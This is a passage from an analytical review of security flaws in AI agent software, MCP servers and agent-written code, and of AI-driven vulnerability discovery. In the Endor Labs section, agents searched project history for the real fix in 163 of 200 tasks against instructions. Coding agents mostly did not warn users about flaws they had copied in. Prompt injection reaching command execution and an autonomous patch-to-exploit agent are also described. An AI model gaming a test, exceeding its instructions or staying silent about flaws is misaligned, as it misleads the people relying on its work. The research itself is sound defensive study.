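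Depending on the method, the count for the same five programs is 303 inherited flaws or nine cases of actual harm. Even those nine cases depended on conditions the researchers had set up, such as a file path chosen to trigger the flaw. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show how often these flaws cause trouble in everyday use. All the flaws were already known and had fixes available. An unknown flaw in a shared library could spread through an agent in the same way, but it would also affect the many conventional programs that use the library.

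### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and data, in late 2024. An MCP server is often a small program that offers something like file search or database access, and any agent that supports the protocol can use it. Researchers have reached very different totals for the number of MCP flaws, even though flaws in something so new and clearly named should be fairly easy to count.

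He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the public CVE register for January 2025 to February 2026 and got 119 records. Most of the valid records concerned other things abbreviated MCP, such as chip packaging and parts of Linux. After removing these and incomplete records, they had 24 flaws, 11 of them in servers. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, ran a nearly identical search in February 2026 and got 116 records. They identified 35 flaws in open-source servers, about three times the 11 server flaws that He, Patel and Wang found.

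Trend Micro, a security company, used keywords and a language model to classify CVEs. It found 95 MCP flaws in 2025, according to *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues. The total since 2018 is 102, with none in 2024, so the other seven must date from before the protocol existed and were probably misclassified. In August 2026, Forkast's *the structural cost of the mcp security crisis* still gave a total of "over 40".

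The studies also disagree about severity. In Trend Micro's study, Girnus and colleagues rate 38.2% of flaws as high or critical, compared with 87.5% in the study by He and colleagues. Part of the gap may be because Trend Micro's total seems to include flaws that nobody had scored. Dates in the smaller dataset are also unreliable. Fourteen of its 24 flaws appear under January 2025 only because their records gave a year and no month, so a monthly chart would show a false spike.

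The studies agree more on the kinds of flaw. In most cases, a server accepts input and uses it in a sensitive operation without checking it properly. Shi and colleagues put 81% of the flaws they studied in this group. Anthropic's server for Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, passed text supplied by the agent straight into commands. An attacker who could influence that text, for instance through prompt injection, could run commands on the developer's computer. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 with the same kind of input checking a conventional program would need.

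CVE records also omit many known flaws. When Shi and colleagues read the public issue reports of 100 popular servers, they found 18 valid flaws that their CVE search had missed. This brought their total to 53 flaws in 45 servers.

Turning any of these counts into a rate requires the number of servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the MCP registry, lists 17,190 servers with a declared code repository in August 2026. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes tests of 414 live servers in July, which found 68 flaws worth reporting. For *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), researchers ran three code scanners on 222 Python servers and found at least one possible weakness in 191 of them. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* covers an AI-driven search of 19,077 repositories. Forkast gives an estimate of 600 to 1,650 exploitable servers, apparently from that search.

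| Method | Result | Per 100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs in open-source servers, divided by registered servers with a code repository | 35 flaws, 17,190 servers | 0.2 flaws |
| AI-driven search of repositories | 600 to 1,650 exploitable servers out of about 19,000 | 3 to 9 servers |
| Tests of live servers | 68 flaws, 414 servers | 16 flaws |
| Automatic scan of Python code | 191 servers with a possible weakness out of 222 | 86 servers |

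The first row is very rough, because the flaws date from before March 2026 and the server count from August. The rows also mix flaws with servers, and many scanner warnings don't point to exploitable flaws. Even so, the range from 0.2 to 86 shows that the result depends mostly on the method. Without similar tests of ordinary web services, we can't tell whether even the live tests found an unusually high number.

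### Coding agents

Coding agents read and change software on a developer's machine, so a flaw in one can expose source code and passwords. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched five popular open-source agents for such flaws: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. Their tool maps each program's parts and safeguards, looks for routes from outside text to sensitive operations, then writes and tests an attack for each route. It found 44 working attacks and took about 40 minutes per program. Twelve of the flaws had CVE numbers by publication.

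The team also compared tools on Langflow. Its own tool found 11 flaws, the earlier AgentFuzz found three, and Agent Audit found none that the team could confirm. A flaw rate based on any one of these tools would depend as much on the tool as on Langflow.

There seems to be no comparable public total for Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot. The nearest figure is from Girnus and colleagues, who counted 74 CVEs in "agentic AI" in 2024 and 263 in 2025. Their count covers many kinds of agents, so it can't show whether coding agents are better or worse than the rest.

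### From counts to rates

That 255% increase was much larger than the 18% rise in CVEs of all kinds in the same year. But a count can rise because more people use a product, more researchers examine it, or its makers publish more of the vulnerabilities they know about.

Something similar happened in 2021, when AI-related CVEs jumped from 194 to 539. Girnus and colleagues call that jump artificial and attribute it to Google's audits of TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems. They consider the growth in 2025 real because it was spread over many products. But the growth would also be spread out if many researchers turned to AI products at the same time. Girnus and colleagues note that Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025, and that vulnerability reports usually surge after the contest adds a new type of product.

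OpenClaw's popularity similarly attracted researchers immediately. Ristig and Hill of IBM also explain that it has so many more advisories than CVEs because the people who assign CVE numbers couldn't keep up.

Makers also decide whether to disclose a flaw and how many advisories to split it into. OpenClaw published thirteen advisories about changeable names, but could have published a single one about a missing identity check. Another company might fix all thirteen adapters in a routine update and announce nothing. A project that reports openly and in detail will look worse than one that doesn't, even if their code is equally good.

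The GitHub data have the same problem on a larger scale. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) covers about 13,700 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database over 19 months. If that pace also held in 2025, the 295 advisories that mention language models would be about 3% of that year's total. A keyword search of advisories can't show whether 3% is high, because it doesn't measure what share of open-source code involves language models.

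Dividing OpenClaw's 470 advisories by its roughly 500,000 copies open to the internet gives about one advisory per 1,000 exposed copies. This rate is nearly useless for judging the code because every copy contains the same flaws, so the rate would halve if the number of copies doubled, even if no flaws were fixed.

The AGENTLENS team found almost nine flaws per coding agent, whereas Palo Alto's search of ordinary open-source software found between three and four per project. These rates are hard to compare because the AGENTLENS team chose five popular agents and used a tool designed for agents, while Palo Alto used a different system on thousands of projects, many of them presumably much smaller.

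Dividing the number of advisories by lines of code would adjust for the difference in size. For OpenClaw, this requires the size of the code that researchers examined between January and April. The comparison also requires the advisory count and code size of a conventional program that does a similar job, such as one that links many chat platforms and runs commands, during its first months of public attention. It would also need to account for how much effort went into searching each program for vulnerabilities, which nobody seems to have recorded for OpenClaw.

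OpenClaw's size clearly adds to its advisory count. Its 15 messaging adapters account for 119 advisories, or about eight each, so an otherwise identical agent with three adapters might have had around 95 fewer. Existing methods would be enough for a better comparison, since a system like Palo Alto's could probably search a few dozen agents and a matched set of conventional programs for vulnerabilities within weeks.

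## Experiments and repository studies of code written by agents

Most software that agents write does not itself contain an agent. Researchers can study this code more directly than software that contains agents, because they can give an agent a task and attack the code it writes, or compare its changes with those people make.

The research began with tools that only completed code as a programmer typed. In 2021 Hammond Pearce, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in situations where a security mistake was likely, and about 40% of its completions were vulnerable. Perry's team and Sandoval's team then studied programmers working with AI help and reached partly conflicting conclusions, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal*.

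Programmers can reject a bad code completion only if they notice it. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* describes a July 2026 study in which 44 professionals did security tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot improved some aspects of how their code worked but did not significantly improve how safely they used programming interfaces, and many didn't notice that their solutions were insecure. Agents write far more code between human checks than a completion tool does.

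### Working code and secure code

In the newest benchmark, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues started from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the flawed code from each project and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning security. The agent then had to write a replacement. Each vulnerability became three tasks, in which the agent rewrote a function, a whole file or a larger part of the program. The removed code averaged 155 lines in the smallest tasks and 4,120 in the largest.

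Two hidden sets of tests graded the code, one by checking whether it worked and the other by carrying out the original attack. The functional tests were needed because a program that does nothing would pass all the security tests.

The team tested six agents on all 450 tasks. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks. It did so at all three sizes for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities. The team then repeated the test with four of the other agents, adding one sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

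| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder helped three of the four agents a great deal. These agents evidently could avoid many of the flaws but didn't do so unless asked.

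In one task, the agent had to rebuild a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi-K3 wrote the code, compiled it and tested it with 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The code read the uploaded file with a standard loader that lets the file create any object in the program, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the loader's safe version.

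The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts were working and secure, and worst on information exposure, where only 0.7% were. Wu and colleagues say the gap arises because checking that data fits in memory is part of writing a function well, while deciding which data a reply may reveal requires a policy that the task didn't include.

These scores don't show that agents write worse code than people. The code that developers originally released fails the security test in all 150 cases because the team chose only cases where it did. The team also favored vulnerabilities with complicated fixes in large projects. A score of 25% therefore measures how often an agent avoids a difficult mistake that the original developers made. Some of the agents' flaws were the same as the developers', since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory.

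Endor Labs (2026), a security company, found a similar gap in April with 200 tasks from 108 open-source projects. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code in 84.4% of tasks but secure code in only 7.8%. The most secure agent, Codex with GPT 5.4, produced secure code in 17.3%. A project's history can contain the real fix, and in one configuration agents searched it in 163 of the 200 tasks, although their instructions forbade it. Endor Labs added safeguards against this, while Wu and colleagues removed the history altogether.

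The tasks in April and October were different, so the rise from 17.3% to 25.1% isn't evidence of progress. Veracode (2026), another security company, repeats its own test, which covers models rather than full agents. In its October edition, the average share of secure results rose from 56% to 62%, and the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, reached 73%. Most of the gain came from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code, but only 18% of those results were secure, compared with 84% for SQL injection.

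### Copying flaws from nearby code

Benchmarks like these test one task at a time, but in practice an agent usually adds to a project that already has flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents repeat those flaws.

In one experiment, agents wrote new web applications in a folder that already held up to five finished ones. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of each finished application. As a control, they ran every task with no other applications present. The new application didn't depend on the finished ones, and the instructions didn't mention them. The 96 tasks came from 24 application designs, each in four programming frameworks. Agents running Claude Opus 5, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each tried every task three times with each version of the folder, or 288 attempts per agent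 per version.

Compared with the control, insecure neighbors lowered the share of working and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points, or about 10 fewer successes in 288 attempts. Secure neighbors raised the share by an average of 4.4 points.

The other experiment used five real projects written in C and C++. The researchers chose 20 places that once had a known memory flaw and that resembled code elsewhere in the same project. They removed the code at each place and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. They also prepared two versions of each project, one where the similar code was safe and one where it was unsafe. To make the second version, they rewrote the similar code to be unsafe if most of it was already safe, or safe if most of it was unsafe. They then ran the agent's program on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

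This experiment also included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and each of the five agents made 100 attempts with the safe version of the similar code and 100 with the unsafe version. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91 times with the safe version and 42 times with the unsafe one. The gap was at least 25 percentage points for every agent and averaged 35.4. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol read a neighboring file and copied its check on the size of the data. When the researchers removed that check from the file, the agent left it out too.

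This experiment had no control condition without similar code, because the tasks depended on the rest of the project. That dependence probably also explains why the gap was much larger than in the web experiment, where agents could ignore the neighboring applications. Here, they had to read the existing code to complete the task.

The instructions changed the size of the effect:

- Agents copied more of the unsafe code when the prompt told them to follow the project's style. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap grew to 55 points.
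- A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for all five agents but didn't close it.
- A general reminder about security also narrowed the gap. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time when the similar code was safe and 68% of the time when it was unsafe.

In the web experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbors. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, not just the insecure code. They didn't copy indiscriminately, though, since neighbors whose flaws couldn't apply to the new application had little consistent effect.

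Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the agents whose C and C++ code contained the flaw. In one copy of each conversation they asked whether the code had any bugs, and in another they asked why the agent had written it that way. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw 69.9% of the time. In 76.5% of explanations, the agents said they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project, and that code had a similar flaw.

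The agents rarely warned the user about the flaw when they finished the task. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of the flawed cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. A review step after each task could catch many of these flaws. However, the researchers asked the agents only about flawed code, so the result doesn't show how often they would report nonexistent bugs in sound code.

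The study also had no human comparison group, and people copy from surrounding files too. The researchers chose tasks where copying was possible, so the average effect in everyday work is probably smaller.

Sun and colleagues worry that each copied flaw becomes a template for others. A rough calculation with their figures suggests that this cycle has a limit. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the time when similar code was safe and 58% of the time when it was unsafe. Suppose that every failure is a flaw and that the failure rate rises in a straight line as more of the similar code becomes unsafe. If *v* is the unsafe share, new code is flawed at a rate of

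0.09 + 0.49*v*.

The unsafe share levels off at about 18%, where new code is as flawed as old code. A project that started below that level would get worse, while one that started above it would improve as new code diluted its flaws. With the general security reminder, the failure rates were 0% and 32%, so the unsafe share would fall toward zero. In both cases the number of flaws would still grow as the agent added code. These figures come from code where mistakes were likely, so a typical project would settle at a lower share.

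### Pull requests from agents and people

Public repositories contain work by both agents and people, so they allow a comparison between the two, which the experiments lack. *Not All Agents Are Equal* covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The pull requests from people came from 810 projects that also had pull requests from agents.

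Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University searched the lines added in 8,933 pull requests for security smells, which are text patterns linked to eight types of weakness, such as passwords written into the code. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Most of the difference came from agents writing fewer passwords into code and using commands that run text as code less often. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, so it had more text that could contain a match.

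Kraishan also checked how often developers reversed a merged change within 90 days. They reversed 6.1% of changes from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% from an agent called Devin, and 11.5% from people. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. Which agent is used could therefore matter more than whether an agent or a person writes the code, although the rates may differ because users give each agent different kinds of work.

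Many of the agents' requests in the comparison must have come from outside the 810 shared projects, because those projects supplied only 9,750 and the figure for reversed Codex changes alone covers 17,756. Text patterns also miss most of what agents did worst in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. For example, no simple pattern can reveal that a program shows one customer's records to another. Patterns can also produce false matches, as when an early version of the search mistook ordinary import lines for a file-access flaw and inflated that category about 150 times before Kraishan corrected it.

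Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared how often 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people introduced bugs in popular Python projects. Agents introduced bugs about as often as people or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They counted bugs of every kind, not security flaws in particular.

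### Changes meant to improve security

Two teams used keywords to find security-related pull requests among the same 33,596 written by agents. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, checked the matches by hand and kept 1,293, or about 4%. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, checked theirs with a language model and kept 675. The first total is almost twice the second because the teams used different keywords and checks.

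Siddiq and colleagues report that agents mostly did supporting work, such as adding tests, writing documentation and improving error handling. Maintainers took longer to review these pull requests than agents' other pull requests and accepted fewer of them.

Rabbi and colleagues tested whether the changes created new problems by running Semgrep, a program that scans code for risky patterns, on each project before and after the change. In 104 of the 675 requests (15.4%), the change added at least one warning. The changes added 853 warnings in total, including 109 in a single request, which the maintainers rejected. More than a third of the new warnings concerned text-matching rules that can become extremely slow on certain inputs, which an attacker could use to make a program hang. Maintainers merged 52.4% of the 675 requests.

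The largest study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), collected 302,579 commits, or saved changes to a project's code, credited to five AI tools in 6,299 projects. Using Semgrep, the study found 22,687 new security warnings in 5,142 of those commits (1.7%). The AI commits added about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed. The study did not compare them with human commits, and anyone who adds more code than they delete will tend to add more warnings than they remove.

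Liu and colleagues also checked a sample of 99 warnings of all kinds by hand and judged 85.9% of them to be real issues, though not necessarily ones an attacker could exploit. For example, about 38% of the security warnings concerned how programs build file paths, which is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the path. Of all the issues the team tracked, including minor ones such as unused variables, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

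The security company DryRun Security reached a very different figure. It had three agents build two applications from scratch, and its own AI reviewer flagged 26 of their 30 pull requests, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026).

| Code examined | Method | Share with at least one warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI-credited commits in public projects (Liu and colleagues) | Semgrep | 1.7% |
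| Agents' pull requests in public projects (*Not All Agents Are Equal*) | Text patterns for eight weaknesses | 2.9% |
| Agents' security-related pull requests (Rabbi and colleagues) | Semgrep | 15.4% |
| Pull requests that built two new applications (Help Net Security) | DryRun's AI reviewer | 87% |

The changes also differed in size and purpose. A commit may alter only a few lines, while DryRun's requests each added a feature such as a login system to a new application. DryRun's scans reported 143 issues during development, but the finished applications had only 26 more issues in total than the code the agents started from. The agents may have fixed some issues in later requests, and the reviewer may have reported others more than once.

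Testing each warning gives a more useful count. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) describes how Theori, also a security company, had AI agents build 28 applications and then scanned them. The scans produced 8,827 detections. Theori removed the duplicates and tried to exploit the rest, which left 434 confirmed flaws, about 5% of the detections and an average of 15.5 per application. These were test applications, so the figure can't be used as a rate for products that companies have reviewed and released.

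### Working out who wrote the code

Researchers who study public repositories have to identify agent-written code from the traces that tools leave behind, whereas in an experiment they know which code an agent wrote because they ran the agent themselves. For example, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified Codex by the prefix "codex/" in the name of a branch (a separate line of work within a project), Devin by its account name, and Claude Code by a line in the pull request that named Claude as co-author.

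These traces are usually reliable when present. Liu and colleagues checked 99 commits by hand and found valid evidence of the AI tool in all of them. But the check doesn't show how many AI-written commits carry no trace. A developer can delete the co-author line, or paste code from a chatbot and commit it under their own name. A commit with an AI label may also contain lines that a person wrote.

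Labels can also mislead in the other direction. *Agents on the Patch Path* searched for agents in the commits that security advisories refer to. The initial search matched 498 advisories, but 29 were false matches on developers whose names resembled an agent's. In another 21, the only evidence was an agent's settings or instruction file, which shows that the project uses an agent but not that the agent wrote the change. The remaining 448 advisories had a commit that directly credits an agent. Advisories usually refer to the commit that fixed a flaw, so most of these agents were probably helping with repairs.

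Missing labels also distort the comparison with human code, because unlabeled AI code counts as human. Suppose people's changes were flawed 3% of the time and agents' changes 6% of the time. If a third of the changes labeled as human came from agents, that group's rate would be 4%, and the difference between the groups would appear to be two percentage points instead of three. If agents were better than people, the same mistake would hide part of their advantage.

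### CVEs traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab tracks publicly disclosed flaws that AI coding tools introduced. The lab found 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The tracker's own page, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, with 43 rated high or critical. These were still the latest figures when Panorama covered the tracker some time after mid-July, so they don't show whether the increase continued.

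The researchers work backward from each fix, as Vibe Security Radar explains:

1. They collect advisories and look for the commit that fixed each flaw.
2. They use a feature of Git called "blame", which names the commit that last changed a line, to find where the flawed lines came from.
3. They check that earlier commit for traces of 40 AI tools.
4. A language model reads the fix and the earlier commit and judges whether that commit really introduced the flaw.

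This comes closer to counting zero-day vulnerabilities than a scan does, because someone reported each flaw and a developer fixed it. The tracker doesn't show that anyone exploited these flaws before the fix.

The total is probably too low, because only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the researchers scanned had a fix they could examine, and they could count a flaw only if the AI tool had left a trace. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they estimate the true number is five to ten times higher. Eight of the ten recent flaws on the tracker's page are attributed to Claude Code. That may be weak evidence about its quality, because Claude Code often signs its commits, which makes its mistakes easier to trace than those of tools that don't.

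The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the advisories with a fix, and ten times as many would be about 7%. Neither figure is evidence that AI tools write safer code than people do, because much of the software in use is older than these tools and people have had longer to find its flaws.

Five of the ten recent flaws are in OpenClaw, so part of the tracker's increase probably reflects the attention on that project. One of the five, which the tracker attributes to Claude Code, is the mistake with changeable display names in OpenClaw's adapter for the chat service Feishu. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the mistake could have spread to so many adapters because agents based new ones on old ones, though people could have done the same.

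### Where the results agree and clash

In the benchmarks, even the best agents left flaws in most of their work, while in public projects agents did about as well as people. Both results can be true because the benchmarks use only tasks where a flaw is likely, and nobody reviews the code before the test. In public projects, people choose what to give an agent, many changes carry little security risk, and maintainers can reject bad ones. The public data are also older. Kraishan's sample ends in July 2025, more than a year before Wu and colleagues tested their agents.

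The studies agree more on which flaws agents leave. Theori expected to find many injection flaws in its 28 applications but found few. Its most common confirmed problem was code that lets one user overload a server, for example by sending unlimited requests. Flaws that let users access other people's data made up 11% of the findings in small applications and 28% in a large one that agents had rewritten from older code. DryRun found broken access control from all three agents in both of its applications. These results match the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, in which agents rarely enforced a policy that nobody had stated. Such flaws depend on how the whole program works, so scanners that look for risky lines are likely to miss them.

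Cross-site scripting barely appeared in Theori's applications, but in Veracode's test only 18% of the code that could have had this flaw was secure. The frameworks that agents use to build whole applications may prevent the flaw automatically, and short test exercises may not use a framework.

Evidence is also mixed on whether vague security reminders help. Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure programming, reported in November 2026 that vague instructions do little, while detailed rules cut its measure of risk by up to 70%. But Wu and colleagues raised the scores of three agents by 15 to 21 points by adding a single vague sentence. The two used different tasks and measures, but both results suggest that agents can write more secure code than they do by default.

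Secure Code Warrior also found 0.24 to 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of AI-written code, depending on the model. It compared this with about 0.08 for human commits, a figure from separate research at Stanford University. But the company acknowledges that the methods differ, so the figures don't establish that AI code has 3 to 46 times as many flaws as human code.

Even a reliable rate wouldn't be enough to measure how much harm agents do, because agents also change how much code people release. By Kraishan's figures, agents' pull requests contained security smells about 37% less often than people's. A project that switched entirely to agents' pull requests would still have more smells if the number of requests grew to more than about 1.6 times what it was. At the software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, pull requests roughly tripled, though people still wrote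 some of them.

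## Counts of flaws found and flaws attacked

The number of publicly disclosed flaws has risen sharply since AI agents began searching for them. The CVE register gained just over 48,000 entries in 2025, according to figures from the security company Black Kite cited in OffSeq's *Cybersecurity statistics of the week* (2026). Greig reports that in September 2026 experts expected 96,000 for that full year. By mid-November, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) put the total at roughly 95,000. Attacks have also increased, though the size of the increase varies between the available counts.

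These totals cover all kinds of software, so they are better evidence of what happens when agents search for flaws than of whether agent software contains more flaws.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that other organizations could use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in their software. According to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), 12 companies agreed to take part, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the people who look after each project's code. Anthropic (2026) published these totals on 2 November:

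| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but more than 31,000 candidates have had no outside review. If the same share of all candidates were real, Anthropic would have found almost 36,000 flaws. However, Anthropic gives priority to the most serious candidates, so the reviewed ones may not be typical.

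Confirmed flaws also go unreported for a time. The firms had confirmed more than three times as many flaws as Anthropic had reported after review, and Anthropic attributes the delay to limited capacity. The unreported flaws remain zero-day vulnerabilities until Anthropic reports them.

Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than the number of confirmed flaws, though a slow one. On 22 May it counted 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to a message on an Openwall mailing list (2026). By November the share of reported flaws with a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458.

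Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, has checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings several times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his November analysis. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Garrity counted 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic counted 629. Anthropic publishes most details of a flaw only after a waiting period, which may explain part of the gap.

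Garrity doubts the 94.2% figure because of the duplicates. Anthropic's definition partly addresses this, because a real flaw counts as confirmed even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. Maintainers want to know more than the percentage measures, which is only how often the model was right that a flaw existed.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analyzed 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. According to VulnCheck, an earlier batch of five had yielded one vulnerability. Curl is only one of 680 projects, and some of its reports may not have had the outside review. Still, rejecting more than half of the reports takes time that a maintainer could spend fixing the others.

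In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without giving enough detail. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right about Mythos, the rise in disclosures doesn't depend on one company's model, and attackers may already have tools that are nearly as good.

### Makers that search their own code

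Companies can move faster than volunteers when they own the code. Mozilla ran Mythos on Firefox 150 before its release and found 271 vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, according to Hackaday, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Of the nearly 1,100 fixes in November, only one fixed a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting. AI tools probably found many of these flaws, but the fixes aren't labeled to show which ones.

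Most of the flaws that AI finds are more than trivial. Google's security researchers identified a group of flaws disclosed in 2026 that AI had probably discovered. Help Net Security reports that half of them could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. The researchers rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk, compared with 69% of the others. They attribute most of this difference to people sending agents to search important software and its most sensitive parts, so the figures don't show that AI is better than people at recognizing dangerous flaws.

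### Disclosed flaws and exploited flaws

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) for the second quarter compared this catalog with the number of flaws disclosed. More than 20,700 flaws became public that quarter, up 36% from the first quarter, while confirmed exploitation rose by 10%. Beazley concluded that the industry was finding and fixing most new flaws before criminals could use them.

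The 10% is based on very few flaws. CISA had confirmed attacks on 44 of the quarter's high-risk flaws, so the first-quarter figure was presumably about 40. Two or three more confirmed attacks in either quarter would have changed the percentage considerably.

For the third quarter, by contrast, the next edition of the *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) counted 36,962 disclosures, up nearly 80%. Among ransomware cases where Beazley could tell how the attackers got in, the share that began with an exploited service doubled from 14% to 28%. Ransomware incidents reported to Beazley also rose by 38%. If Beazley could identify the entry route equally often in both quarters, the number of cases that began with exploitation rose by a factor of about 2.8.

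A catalog of exploited flaws may not show a change like this, because it lists each flaw once, however many victims it has. But Beazley's cases come from its own clients, so they may not match the trend elsewhere.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers a longer period, with disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about 67% in the monthly rate. The rise was steeper for flaws that Google rates as high risk, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

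Of the flaws disclosed in 2026, 0.23% had been exploited. That share and the count of 141 exploited flaws imply about 61,000 disclosures in eight months, or 7,600 a month. Black Kite's total for 2025 averages 4,000 a month. On these figures, disclosures rose by about 90% and exploitation by about 67%, roughly three-quarters as much. In Beazley's figures for the second quarter, exploitation grew only a little more than a quarter as fast as disclosures.

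In Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 says that an explosion of exploitation to match the boom in discovery "hasn't materialized." He adds that only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI as part of an operation. But that percentage measures how often investigators noticed and reported AI use. Attackers who use AI to prepare an attack may leave no sign of it on the victim's machines, and attacks can also increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

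### Zero-days used in attacks

About three in five of the exploited flaws Google recorded in 2026 were zero-days, and the rest were n-days. Google's yearly reviews contain the longest series of counts for zero-days alone. Charrier and colleagues give the totals for 2023 to 2025, and the 2026 total below is Google's monthly average multiplied by eight.

| Period | Zero-days exploited | Average per month |
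|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
| January to August 2026 | about 88 | 11 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 132 exploited zero-days, well above the record of 100. The monthly rate rose by more than a third, from about 8 to 11, although Infosecurity Magazine and ITPro both describe the increase as marginal.

However, August alone had 22 zero-days, which accounts for roughly half of the increase. The previous seven months had about 66 in total, or between 9 and 10 a month. At the 2025 rate of about 8 a month, seven months would produce 56, and chance alone could easily move that total by seven or eight. The months before August are therefore weak evidence of a lasting rise, and August's unusual count doesn't show what will follow.

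The count also depends on how attackers combine flaws. Breaking into a modern phone can take a chain of three or more flaws, and Google counts each one. Charrier and colleagues give this as one reason mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Investigators had also become better at recovering whole chains, where before they had sometimes found only one part. Either change raises the total even if the number of attacks stays the same.

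Google attributes most of the growth in exploitation to n-days. By its rounded averages, attackers used about 7.5 more flaws a month in 2026 than in 2025, and about 3 of those were zero-days. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and public descriptions of flaws because this takes less work than finding new ones. In November, Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that Google had found an operation in which an AI agent turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help.

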